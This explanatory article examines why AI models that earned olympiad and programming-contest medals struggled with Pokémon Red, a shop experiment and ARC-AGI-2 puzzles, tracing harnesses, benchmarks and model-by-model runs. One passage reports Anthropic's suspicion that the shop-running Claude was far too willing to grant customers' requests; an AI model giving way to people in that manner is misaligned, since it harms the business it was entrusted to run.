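# Why AI models that win mathematics medals have failed at Pokémon, shop-keeping and visual puzzles

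## The contrast and four ways to explain it

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text. The large ones, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, also write programs, work through proofs, take in images and operate other software. Their abilities are uneven in a way that people's rarely are. In 2025 the best of them matched the strongest students in mathematics and programming contests, while models of the same generation got lost in Pokémon, a children's video game.

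In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's coordinators graded the solutions. OpenAI also announced a gold-level result on the same problems (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). In September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

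The failures date from the same year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, sometimes spent days stuck in a single area of Pokémon Red, a 1990s Game Boy game. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the same model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and failed to make money. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The set includes only puzzles that at least two ordinary people could solve (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025).

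Different systems produced the successes and the failures. The contest entries were an enhanced Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model working alongside GPT-5, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon and ran the shop. Differences between systems may therefore explain some of the contrast, but probably not much of it. *Research Notes* describes an April 2025 test in which an anonymous experimenter tried Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red with nearly identical software around each. All three had trouble finding the stairs out of the first room.

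### One turn of a game-playing agent

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button by itself. To make it play a game, a programmer puts it in a loop. Software captures a screenshot and sends it to the model, which writes out some reasoning and names a button. The software then presses that button in an emulator (a program that imitates the Game Boy) and sends back a new screenshot. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, one pass through the loop is called a step, and the software around the model is called the harness.

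Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reproduces a typical step. Claude was walking towards grid position (24,24) when a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, attacked. The model wrote that its strategy was to flee such fights and conserve its resources, and then it pressed one button. Other steps contain several presses, so step counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it does not see the character walk, and if the character bumps into a tree, the model has to work that out from the next screenshot.

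Models read and write in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, and images are turned into tokens too. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. An olympiad problem takes up a tiny part of the window, but a game of Pokémon does not fit. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes play lasting tens of thousands of interactions, well past the model's usual limit. Developers have two common remedies. In compaction, the model replaces the older part of the run with a summary. The model can also keep notes in text files outside the window and read them later, which the shop needed for the same reason. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has no record of anything missing from both the window and the notes.

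Most harnesses do much more than send screenshots to the model and button presses to the game. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a comparison from April 2025, reports that the best-known Claude and Gemini harnesses both supplied written advice on how to play, extra information drawn over the screenshot, facts read from the game's memory, storage for plans and a tool for finding walking routes. Both also ran a second copy of the model to criticise the first and try to steer it out of common mistakes. Each of these parts compensates for some weakness in the model, but the two harnesses gave different amounts of help. Gemini's had more detailed labels and a text map of the surroundings, and Gemini got further in the game. The developer of Gemini's harness attributed the lead to his harness being better and asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark.

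So a score in an agent test depends on both the model and its harness. This makes models harder to compare, but it also lets experimenters test the causes of failure by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the harness and seeing whether play improves.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The obvious explanation is poor perception, where perception means correctly extracting from an image what is there, where it is and how many there are. Julian Togelius, a games researcher, put this first among the difficulties in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, since a model must work out what the pixels mean before it can use them sensibly. On this account, the models reasoned as well in Pokémon as in the contests but worked from bad input. If that is right, supplying the scene as text should close the gap.

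*Research Notes* tried something close to this. It replaced the screenshot with a collision map, a chart from the game's memory that shows which squares a character can walk on, and asked the models to build a navigation map from it. Hardly any produced a credible one. This is evidence that poor eyesight isn't the whole explanation, though weaker evidence than it might seem. A map typed out in characters reaches the model as one long string of tokens, so even without pixels the model still has to do spatial reasoning that a person does at a glance, such as working out that one square lies directly above another.

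Poor perception also explains little of the other two failures. The shop agent worked through chat messages, e-mail and web searches, and had hardly anything to look at. The ARC-AGI-2 grids use symbols with ten possible values, so a tester can type them out as rows of digits.

The memory explanation is that models lose information that no longer fits in their context window. A contest problem is short and self-contained, whereas a game or a business depends on things that happened thousands of steps ago. If lost information is the cause, better notes or a longer window should fix the failures. Early reports disagree about how much memory matters. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the substantial challenges in the shop, but the Pokémon experimenter thought memory was a less serious problem than the others once the harness summarised the history and stored some facts separately. Permanent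 labels for places on the map stopped Claude from forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, but the overall gain was marginal.

Giving a model more room for notes does not help it decide what to write down. According to *Research Notes*, models often failed to record the solution to a puzzle that had taken them a very long time, because they had no sense of how long it had taken. It is hard to say whether that is a failure of memory or of judgement. One test is to add the missing fact to the notes by hand, and if the agent then acts correctly, the problem was memory.

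Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal and acting consistently over hundreds or thousands of steps when the model has the information it needs. That condition separates coherence from memory. If poor coherence explains the failures, errors should grow as the run gets longer, even when the model can see every relevant fact.

Long tasks are hard even for an agent whose coherence never declines. Suppose it gets each step right with the same probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the run. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 99.9%, that is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 steps. Players can recover from most slips in Pokémon, so the formula underestimates their chance of finishing a real game. Loss of coherence is a stronger claim, that the error rate itself rises during the run. The later parts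 of a game are usually harder anyway, so testing this claim requires giving the agent the same decision early and late in a run.

An episode with o3 shows what such a failure might look like. The model got the position of the balls containing the player's first Pokémon wrong by a few squares, then acted on that position for hundreds of steps even though repeated screenshots contradicted it. The experimenter thought the mistake persisted because o3 was unusually good at recalling its own earlier text. Claude 3.7 was better at dropping a false assumption. If that reading is correct, better memory made the play worse, the opposite of what the memory explanation predicts. But this is an anecdote about one persistent error, and it doesn't show that errors become more frequent as a task gets longer.

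The broadest explanation is that the models lack general ability, meaning the ability to learn an unfamiliar kind of task quickly, as opposed to skill at tasks that training has prepared them for. The ARC puzzles grew out of this distinction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts that the 2019 paper introducing them proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, not by how well it performs any particular task. On this view, the medals reflect preparation. The Gemini result offers some support, since Luong and Lockhart report extra training on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of solutions and general tips for olympiad problems. However, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), said the company had trained no model specifically for the ICPC. That leaves open how many contest-style problems were in the models' ordinary training data.

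If the models lack general ability, they should still fail at unfamiliar tasks after the harness has made up for the other three weaknesses with an accurate description of the scene, complete notes, and a task short enough for coherence not to matter. ARC-AGI-2 comes close to meeting those conditions, because each puzzle fits in the context window and doesn't take a long series of actions to solve. So the 3% score is better evidence about general ability than anything in Pokémon, a game the models had memorized plenty about. Claude could name the gym leaders, the game's bosses, and the order in which a player must beat them. But the low score isn't conclusive, because Chollet and colleagues deliberately built puzzles that require several interacting rules at once, and models might be bad at that without being bad at learning in general.

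Another problem is that this explanation partly depends on ruling out the others. If a harness describes the scene badly, or notes omit the crucial fact, the resulting failure will look like a lack of general ability.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The four explanations can all be true at once, and they reinforce each other. In o3's case, a misread position stayed in the run's history and kept affecting its play, so an error of perception persisted because of something closer to a failure of coherence. The shop's agent announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. The decision may have dropped out of its context window and notes, or it may have still been there and had no effect. Anthropic also suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant customers' requests, a cause outside all four explanations.

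When a failure has several causes, fixing only one can mislead. If an agent cannot see the exit from a maze and also cannot remember which corridors it has tried, better vision alone may leave it wandering, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that vision was not a problem. Improvements have also tended to arrive together. Claude beat Pokémon Red in 2026, and *On getting unstuck* describes steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision rather than a single breakthrough. The harness had also changed by then. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says that the critic and some visual hints had been removed, and that nobody knows for certain how earlier models would have done with the new version.

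Instead of adjusting a harness piece by piece, researchers can test models on tasks that leave out one difficulty. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* uses text adventures, which have no pictures but still require sustained reasoning over a long and growing context. If an agent fails at them, poor vision cannot be the cause, but poor memory, incoherence or limited general ability could be.

A controlled experiment on Pokémon itself would be slow and fairly expensive. The anonymous experimenter paid about 30 dollars per 2,000 steps, which is enough steps for a typical model to choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town. Luck also matters a great deal, because the time Claude needed to leave one cave varied wildly between attempts. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* says a rigorous comparison needs at least ten full playthroughs. At the speed of early 2025, those would have taken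 perhaps a year, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones being tested.

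## Claude's fifteen months with Pokémon Red

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, began working on a Pokémon-playing Claude as a side project around June 2024. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how the model copes with very long tasks. Early on, it was a big event when Claude managed to leave the player's house. After the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, he put the game on a public livestream, and he restarted the game with later models. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026.

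The stream is an unusually long record of related models facing the same obstacles, but it isn't an experiment, because Hershey changed the harness between models and later models usually had a single run each. Most of the detail comes from viewers who watched the stream and read Claude's reasoning on screen, and the same viewer wrote the fullest accounts of the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 runs. The step counts are fairly reliable because the stream displayed them, but the explanations of Claude's behavior are a few people's interpretations.

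### What the harness supplied

The blog post *Claude Plays Pokemon* fully describes the original harness. After every move, Claude received a screenshot and facts that the software had read from the game's memory: the name of the area, the character's coordinates, money, badges, items, and the health and moves of each Pokémon on the team. Markings showed which tiles (map squares) the character could walk on. Hershey added the memory data because Claude often misread the screen. Claude therefore never had to work out its position from the picture, but it still mistook an ordinary house in Cerulean City for the Pokémon Center and tried to go in.

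Claude could press buttons, edit its notes or use a navigation tool. It gave the tool a pair of coordinates, and the tool worked out the shortest route and pressed the buttons. But a commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* pointed out that the coordinates had to be on the current screen. The tool could take the character round a corner but could not find the way through a maze. If a long wall stood in the way, Claude itself had to decide to walk away from its destination to get around the wall.

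Each time the history was compacted, the second copy of the model, which viewers called Critic Claude, checked the notes for errors and gaps. Claude also had standing instructions to distrust what it remembered about Pokémon from training. Hershey deliberately kept the setup fairly simple. His open-source starter version, quoted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, has the same core of screenshots and memory data.

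### Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches its limit

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's second run took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels near the start of the game. Claude won two of the eight gym badges and reached Vermilion City, then stalled because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. The run ended after 35,000 steps, which Bradshaw counts as "actions".

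In the third run, Claude knew from its training that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, its next destination. The game uses that name for the road on both sides of Mt. Moon, so Claude wrongly concluded that it could reach the city without going through the mountain's cave. Better vision probably wouldn't have corrected this mistake. According to a viewer who commented on Bradshaw's post, Claude kept wandering into the cave by accident and making good progress. It then let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which sent it back outside, and resumed its search for a road that didn't exist. After one of these returns, it deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had already got through. It reached Cerulean City after nearly 70 hours, and another viewer credits Critic Claude with spotting the loop.

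Bradshaw estimated that Claude needed about 140 hours to win three badges, and compared this with 26 hours for an average person to finish the whole game. One commenter objected that the 26 hours came from a website where people log how long they took to finish games, so the figure leaves out everyone who gave up. Another remembered getting stuck in the game's first room at the age of eight or nine, because the player has to stand on a mat and press down to leave. Bradshaw answered that a person tries new things and learns more from mistakes, and the days Claude spent repeating the same few wrong moves support his view.

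By April 2025 the stream had passed 215,000 steps. Claude had obtained Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, at about step 118,000, and had been more or less stuck for the roughly 500 hours since. It could not get past the Team Rocket Hideout, an underground maze, or the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all failed at the same two places, although they reached that point in the story faster.

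Opus 4's run is the most informative of these failures. When Hershey relaunched the stream with Opus 4, he said it planned far better than its predecessor. After learning that it needed ten species of Pokémon to get Flash, it spent about 24 hours catching them without getting distracted. But it read the Game Boy screen only about as well as before, and although its better planning got it to the same barriers sooner, it did not get past them.

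### Opus 4.5 and the fixation on an expected object

Opus 4.5, which took over the stream in late 2025, finally passed both barriers. It recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came on screen, used its notes more reliably, and noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

Changes to the harness also helped the model get through the Hideout, where earlier models had failed. The floor there has arrow tiles that send the character spinning off in a fixed direction. According to an excerpt from the project's list of changes that Joshua Levine posted, the navigation tool now treated these tiles as off limits, so planned routes no longer crossed them by accident. The software also waited for the character to stop moving before it took the next screenshot. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* judges that this made the Hideout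 easier but not trivial.

Opus 4.5 still made strange mistakes, and viewers noticed that the worst came when it was close to its goal. The way to Erika's Gym is blocked by a small tree, which the player has to remove with a move called Cut. Claude spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building looking for an open path, even though it walked past the tree in plain view. It knew that Cut had something to do with getting in, and tried to use it on the gym's roof.

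In the Hideout, Claude was looking for an elevator that lay to the right, but from one spot the only way forward was over two arrow tiles on the left. Claude visited that spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. Missing them added about 9,000 steps. Near the elevator, Claude also mistook a grey wall for the elevator, although it had seen the real one earlier. It stepped onto green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, a mistake it hardly ever made elsewhere in the maze.

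The viewer's explanation is that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each piece of the input matters for the next output, screens out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. People absorbed in a task can similarly miss a large, obvious object in front of them. The viewer was guessing, without access to the model's internals. But the behaviour alone rules out the simplest perception explanation, that Claude could not make out the tree. Claude would walk past it while looking for an open path, then give up on the path and spot the tree minutes later on the way back. The picture was no clearer by then, but Claude no longer expected to see something else.

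Leaving the gym also helped. Claude eventually gave up on it, completed the Hideout and came back more than 13,000 steps later. It then found the right tree almost immediately.

### An ignored key and a mansion full of switches

An expectation delayed Claude even longer in Silph Co., an office tower with many floors. The player needs a Card Key to open its doors, and the key lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless, which no earlier Claude had done. It often didn't notice them, although the harness attached a small text label to each one. When it did notice the Card Key, it tended to dismiss it as an irrelevant character. It searched the floors repeatedly for weeks, until it picked up the key on one visit for no apparent reason. The tower took just over 50,000 steps,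 compared with 29,000 for the entire game up to that point.

The underlying cause was Claude's false belief about which objects were worth examining, which it never rechecked. Poor perception doesn't explain the failure, because Claude had a text label indicating that something was there. Limited memory made the problem worse, since the tower has more floors than Claude could keep track of.

The next obstacle, the Safari Zone, had worried viewers more than any other. Opus 4.5 got through it in 8,000 steps by searching methodically and writing down where it had been. But it left behind an item it needed to get Strength, the move for pushing boulders. When it discovered the mistake much later, it used its notes to go straight back.

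This method failed in the Cinnabar Mansion. Switches in the building open some barriers and close others, so the player has to work out what each press has changed, including off screen. Claude couldn't work out how the presses affected the barriers, and it wrote wrong conclusions in its notes and then relied on them. It spent 112,000 steps over several months on the mansion, and when it found the key it needed, the viewer attributed this to luck. Unlike a correct note about the Safari Zone, a correct note about a barrier can be out of date after the next switch press, so good note-taking is not enough unless the player also understands how the switches work.

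By the time Opus 4.5 was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, the run had reached about 230,000 steps. About 70 per cent of those steps were in Silph Co. and the mansion.

### Could Claude see the switch in Victory Road?

To get through Victory Road, the player pushes boulders onto floor switches that open barriers elsewhere in the cave. Each switch looks like a small circle on one tile. Opus 4.5 was still stuck there when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey restarted the game with the new model. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months.

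*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says that neither model could see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing a boulder onto every tile it could reach. Each later puzzle had more possible positions, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch.

Another close viewer, commenting on that account, remembers it differently. This viewer says Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5, could tell that the tile looked different from the ones around it. Claude often guessed that it was an item and, as usual with items, ignored it. At other times it dismissed the tile as floor decoration. Occasionally it did suspect a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. The viewer recalls that Claude at one point had a note describing what a switch looks like, which helped with the puzzles that followed until Claude deleted it while tidying its files. Claude sometimes wrote that it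 should find the right tile before moving any boulders, but then it would get distracted by a ladder or go back to walking into walls in case one of them was an invisible door.

If Claude couldn't see the switches, the timing makes sense. Opus 4.6 had become much faster at nearly everything else but gained nothing here, whereas Opus 4.7 had better vision, saw the switches and got through. Not seeing the switches would also explain the brute-force search and the growing doubt. The deleted note doesn't fit this explanation, though, because a written description of a switch is no use to a model that can't distinguish the switch from the floor.

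The second viewer attributes the failure to reasoning and visual memory, which fits the note, the deliberate solutions and the talk of decoration. A child reaching this cave doesn't know what a switch looks like either, the viewer points out, but remembers what items look like by that stage and so won't mistake the switch for one. Once the child sees that the odd tile isn't an item, it is the obvious place to push a boulder. This explanation also fits what happened after Claude's vision improved. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 had identified a switch to the left from both its notes and its stored screenshots, but still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. However, the explanation doesn't directly show why the puzzles became solvable with Opus 4.7 in particular. The reason would have to be the stored screenshots or the model's greater tendency to try something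 else.

The two accounts are probably closer than they sound, because a model can see an object without recognising what it is. Opus 4.7 could see the trees that block paths but did not always realise that it could cut them down. Opus 4.6 may similarly have seen that the switch tile differed from its neighbours, but not clearly enough to tell what it was for. A better player would have investigated the tile anyway. If the second viewer's memory is right, Opus 4.6 was not completely blind to the switch, and better reasoning might have got it through with the eyesight it had. A good test would start Opus 4.6 at the entrance to the cave with one added line in its notes describing a switch. Neither account includes such a run.

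### What was different in the winning run

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools. One enlarged a chosen part of the screen, which often helps models with small details even though it adds no information. Opus 4.7 used it to read the arrows in the Team Rocket Hideout but could see the Victory Road switches without it. The other tool saved screenshots to look at later. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which marks a shop in later games. When it found the real shop, it checked its saved screenshot and worked out that the earlier building must have been the Center.

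Besides dropping the critic and the visual hints, Hershey had cut general advice from the instructions and lifted limits on notes and button presses that he had once imposed to prevent mistakes. Claude could now queue longer sequences of buttons in a single step and press A several times in a row in dialogues and menus. One viewer thought this mattered more than the zoom tool, because Claude could run away from wild Pokémon in fewer steps, so these interruptions used less of the context window while it was in the middle of a boulder puzzle.

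Luck may also have helped. Dig is a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, and earlier Claudes used it when they got confused, which reset the puzzles and erased their progress. Opus 4.7 happened to find Dig when its team was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer considered this a stroke of luck, but another thought Dig would only have wasted time, since Claude's notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough for it to solve them again quickly, as it did several times unnecessarily.

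Because of the longer button sequences, a lower step count doesn't show that Claude played more efficiently. One viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground. Even so, Opus 4.6 might not have been faster if it had been allowed longer sequences, because it might have used them to make bigger mistakes.

Step counts for individual obstacles can also include work done elsewhere, because the game lets players tackle many obstacles in different orders and Opus 4.7 often left a dungeon when it ran into difficulty. Sometimes that work was pointless. For example, Claude left one dark tunnel to fetch Flash, a move that lights up dark areas, although the harness already marked the walkable tiles there.

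### Which changes moved the result

The places where runs stopped are better evidence than the step counts, because Claude can't work out where to push a boulder just by entering a longer sequence of buttons. Opus 4 planned much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but saw about equally well, and it got no further in the game. Opus 4.5 saw better and got past the obstacles that had stopped earlier models, with help from its notes and from changes to the arrow tiles. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in a small fraction of the steps, then stopped at the same kind of puzzle. Claude got further when its vision improved, while the other improvements mostly made it faster.

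*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* comes to a similar conclusion about the last stage. It says that Opus 4.7's improved vision happened to be what was missing, though the model was not better than Opus 4.6 in every way. Some readers of the post wondered whether Anthropic had trained the model on Pokémon after all the publicity. Others replied that the company would have done so sooner, and that the gains looked like a continuation of earlier ones. There isn't enough public information to tell who is right. Anthropic later reported that another model, Claude Fable 5, had finished the related game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone.

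Of the changes made for the winning run, the zoom tool probably contributed least, because Claude hardly used it where it mattered. The stored screenshots helped occasionally. The longer button sequences may have helped Claude focus on a puzzle, but nobody tried the run without them. Recognising the switches probably contributed most, whether that took sharper vision or better judgement about an odd-looking tile. Opus 4.7 still had to work out how to get each boulder into place, and after losing a close final battle it bought healing items before trying again.

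## How much the harness did in other Pokémon runs

On May 2, 2025, a year before Claude finished Pokémon Red, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is almost the same game. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, built the harness and streamed the run, which took 813 hours. He then started again with a newer release of the model and a completed harness, and the second run took 406.5 hours, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

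Gemini's early finish owes a lot to how Zhang worked. Hershey kept Claude's setup fairly simple, whereas Zhang wanted a harness that could get a model through the whole game, and he changed it during the first run as problems came up. He writes in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that he never gave Gemini specific hints, except that it had to talk to a Team Rocket member twice to get a key. He didn't change the harness during the second run, so that run is better evidence of what the model and the finished harness could do together.

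### The work that Gemini's harness took over

Most parts of the harness did something that a human player does without help.

| Part of the harness | What Gemini got from it | What a person does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | The character's position, the state of the team and the type of each tile, such as water, grass or a tree that Cut removes | Reads the screen |
| Text map | Every tile explored so far, a count of visits to it, and the exits to other areas | Remembers the layout |
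| Pathfinder | Routes planned by a second copy of Gemini | Finds a way through the maze |
| Boulder strategist | Solutions from another copy, whose instructions explained the boulder puzzles | Works out the rules, then the solution |
| Summaries and goals | A summary after every 100 turns and a ranked list of goals | Keeps the story and the plan in mind |
| Critic | Comments from another copy every 25 turns | Notices mistakes |

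Zhang defended the map by saying that people build a mental map as they play and that models could not yet do so. The map showed only tiles Gemini had already explored, so Gemini still had to find its own way into new areas.

The pathfinder was the same language model that was playing the game, whereas Claude's navigation tool was ordinary route-planning software. The pathfinder had narrower instructions, which were to simulate a search procedure in its reasoning and then check the route against the map. It often worked through more than 100,000 tokens of context and found routes of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. The model was still doing the planning, but it had an accurate description of the area and only one problem to solve.

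For part of the first run, Zhang removed the pictures to test how much they mattered, and Gemini played about as well from text alone. This comes close to testing the perception explanation, and the result supports it, since a 2025 model could finish the game once it no longer had to read the screen. The models in *Research Notes* had done badly with a text map, but they had to build a navigation map themselves, whereas Zhang's software built one for Gemini. Even so, 406 hours is much longer than the 26 that Bradshaw cited for a person. Some of the difference is the model's thinking time, but Gemini also made mistakes unrelated to vision.

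Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road by itself, and Zhang added the strategist when progress on the other two was slow. Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, spent months in the same cave. Gemini's map labelled tiles by type and the strategist's instructions described the task, so Gemini probably never had to decide whether an odd-looking tile was a switch. This fits the view that Claude had more trouble recognising the switches than planning the pushes.

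### What still depended on the model

Even with a good harness, some models played badly. Zhang also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, in the same harness, where it made much slower progress and often failed to find even simple routes. He later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, a sequel (*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*). According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*, the newer model won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final boss, while the older one had won four badges.

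Gemini's second run of Pokémon Blue took half as long as its first, and the reason is less clear. The second run had a better harness from the start, but Zhang had also switched to a newer release of the model and changed its instructions. Any of these changes could have helped Gemini get through the Safari Zone in five attempts, down from 17 in the first run.

Some of Gemini's errors resemble Claude's. Gemini had trouble in several places where the goal looked close but the right route started by leading away from it. In the Team Rocket Hideout, for example, the staircase it needed was a short distance to the south but could only be reached by a long detour. The pathfinder solved the Hideout maze at the first attempt when it got the whole puzzle at once. It was the same model as the main agent, so the model could solve such mazes. But the main agent was also handling the rest of the game,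 and *Gemini 2.5* notes that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

The harness could also make matters worse. A false belief about the game could get into Gemini's summaries and list of goals, where the model kept reading it as fact. The critic sometimes introduced such beliefs. At one point Gemini reasoned that a guard blocking an entrance might move if Gemini walked into a house and out again.

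OpenAI's models had their own harness, so their results are also hard to compare with those of other models. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in 6,470 steps, while Claude Opus 4.5 took about 230,000 steps in a run it didn't finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed a Pokémon game in 173 hours, which can't be compared directly with a step count.

### One route for every agent

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) uses these runs as examples of what went wrong with Pokémon as a test. The developers used different games, harnesses and measures of success, so nobody could separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

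Their remedy is a fixed stretch of Pokémon Emerald, from the start of the game to the defeat of the first gym leader, divided into 15 milestones. Agents receive the screen and some facts about their team, such as species, levels and health, but no data on items, moving obstacles or the state of puzzles. The game keeps running while a model thinks, so slow reasoning adds to the time taken. Karten and colleagues also classify each system by how it represents the game, which tools and memory it has, what feedback it gets and whether its developers trained the model further, in order to separate the harness's effect from the model's.

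Researchers ran five leading models in one harness, which included a route-planning program and separate helpers for battles and puzzles. They also held a public competition in 2025, in which six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the route.

| Player | Time to beat the first gym leader |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
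| Fastest team relying on a language model during play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, on average | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Heatz used a language model only for preparation, to split the route into small goals and write a script for each one. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the scripts and improved it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The network played much faster than a language model that has to reason before every action.

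The fastest language-model entry was seven minutes slower than the average person. The livestreams had suggested a much larger gap, but the route covers only the opening of the game and leaves out the long caves and multi-floor buildings where Claude and Gemini lost most of their time.

In the organisers' harness, the slowest Claude run took more than eight times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. But without a harness, the leading models of the time completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Models did better in harnesses made for programming, such as Claude Code, but lost track of their progress in the game. The same models finished the route in the organisers' specialised harness, so their failure to stay on course depended partly on how the software organised memory and plans.

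A separate contest covered only battles between two players. Software gave the language models each battle as text, and a battle lasts only about 20 to 100 turns, so misreading the screen or forgetting earlier events should matter little. Yet all 16 places in the final rounds went to teams using reinforcement learning or search. Their programs specialise in Pokémon, and many had learned from millions of battles, so losing to them doesn't show that language models lack general ability.

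Karten and colleagues compared the Pokémon battle results of 16 language models with their scores on 49 standard benchmarks. Two underlying factors accounted for 91% of the variation in the benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in the battle results. Several models with leading benchmark scores did badly in battles. Sixteen models is a small sample, but the result suggests that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model plays, even when it can read the game perfectly.

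### From raw screenshots to FireRed

VideoGameBench, another 2025 benchmark, gave models almost no help. They received raw screenshots, chose which buttons to press and had to keep up with a game running in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of the games, and scores on Pokémon Crystal ranged from 0 to 0.9%, as Hu (2026) reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*.

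In June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's run of FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red. It said the model had received only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools. If the run went as Anthropic described it, poor perception no longer kept a model from finishing the game. But the company did not release the harness or publish the step count, the cost or the number of attempts, and one success in one attempt would be much stronger evidence than one in fifty.

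Hu, a Pokémon fan who had already built a small harness, tried to reproduce the result in July. Descriptions of such harnesses can be misleading. Hu examined nine well-known open-source harnesses, and only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

Hu's own harness has about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model summarised the recent history and the software discarded the old screenshots. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, which made the text harder to read. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. When the run ended at 2,000 turns, Fable 5 had beaten four trainers on the next road, and the total cost was $73.50.

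The model learned some things from play. Early on, it walked into a ledge, searched along it for a gap and wrote down that a character can cross ledges only downwards. The note survived dozens of summaries, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again. But it also took needless detours and retested walls.

This single run covers only the first of eight badges, so it supports only part of Anthropic's claim. Hu considers the rest a matter of budget and estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum. The estimate is shaky. It assumes that a person needs about 25 hours and that the 2,000 turns advanced the game's clock by 19 minutes. Those assumptions give about 158,000 turns and 5,800 dollars. The 19-minute figure is odd, because the session lasted nearly seven hours and Hu says the game never paused. The pace is also unlikely to stay steady,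 because the hardest mazes come later.

### Knowing what comes next

When Hu read the model's reasoning, the success seemed to depend partly on prior knowledge of the game. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote down which one its rival would take and that a battle would follow. It also planned to travel to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back, although the game did not produce the parcel until turn 219. The screen was in Chinese, but the notes used the English names of people and towns.

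Hu had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. The instruction could not remove that knowledge, and a model that recognises a scene will probably recall what happens next. Hu acknowledges that the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its decisions, but the name of an item that had not yet appeared could not have come from the screen.

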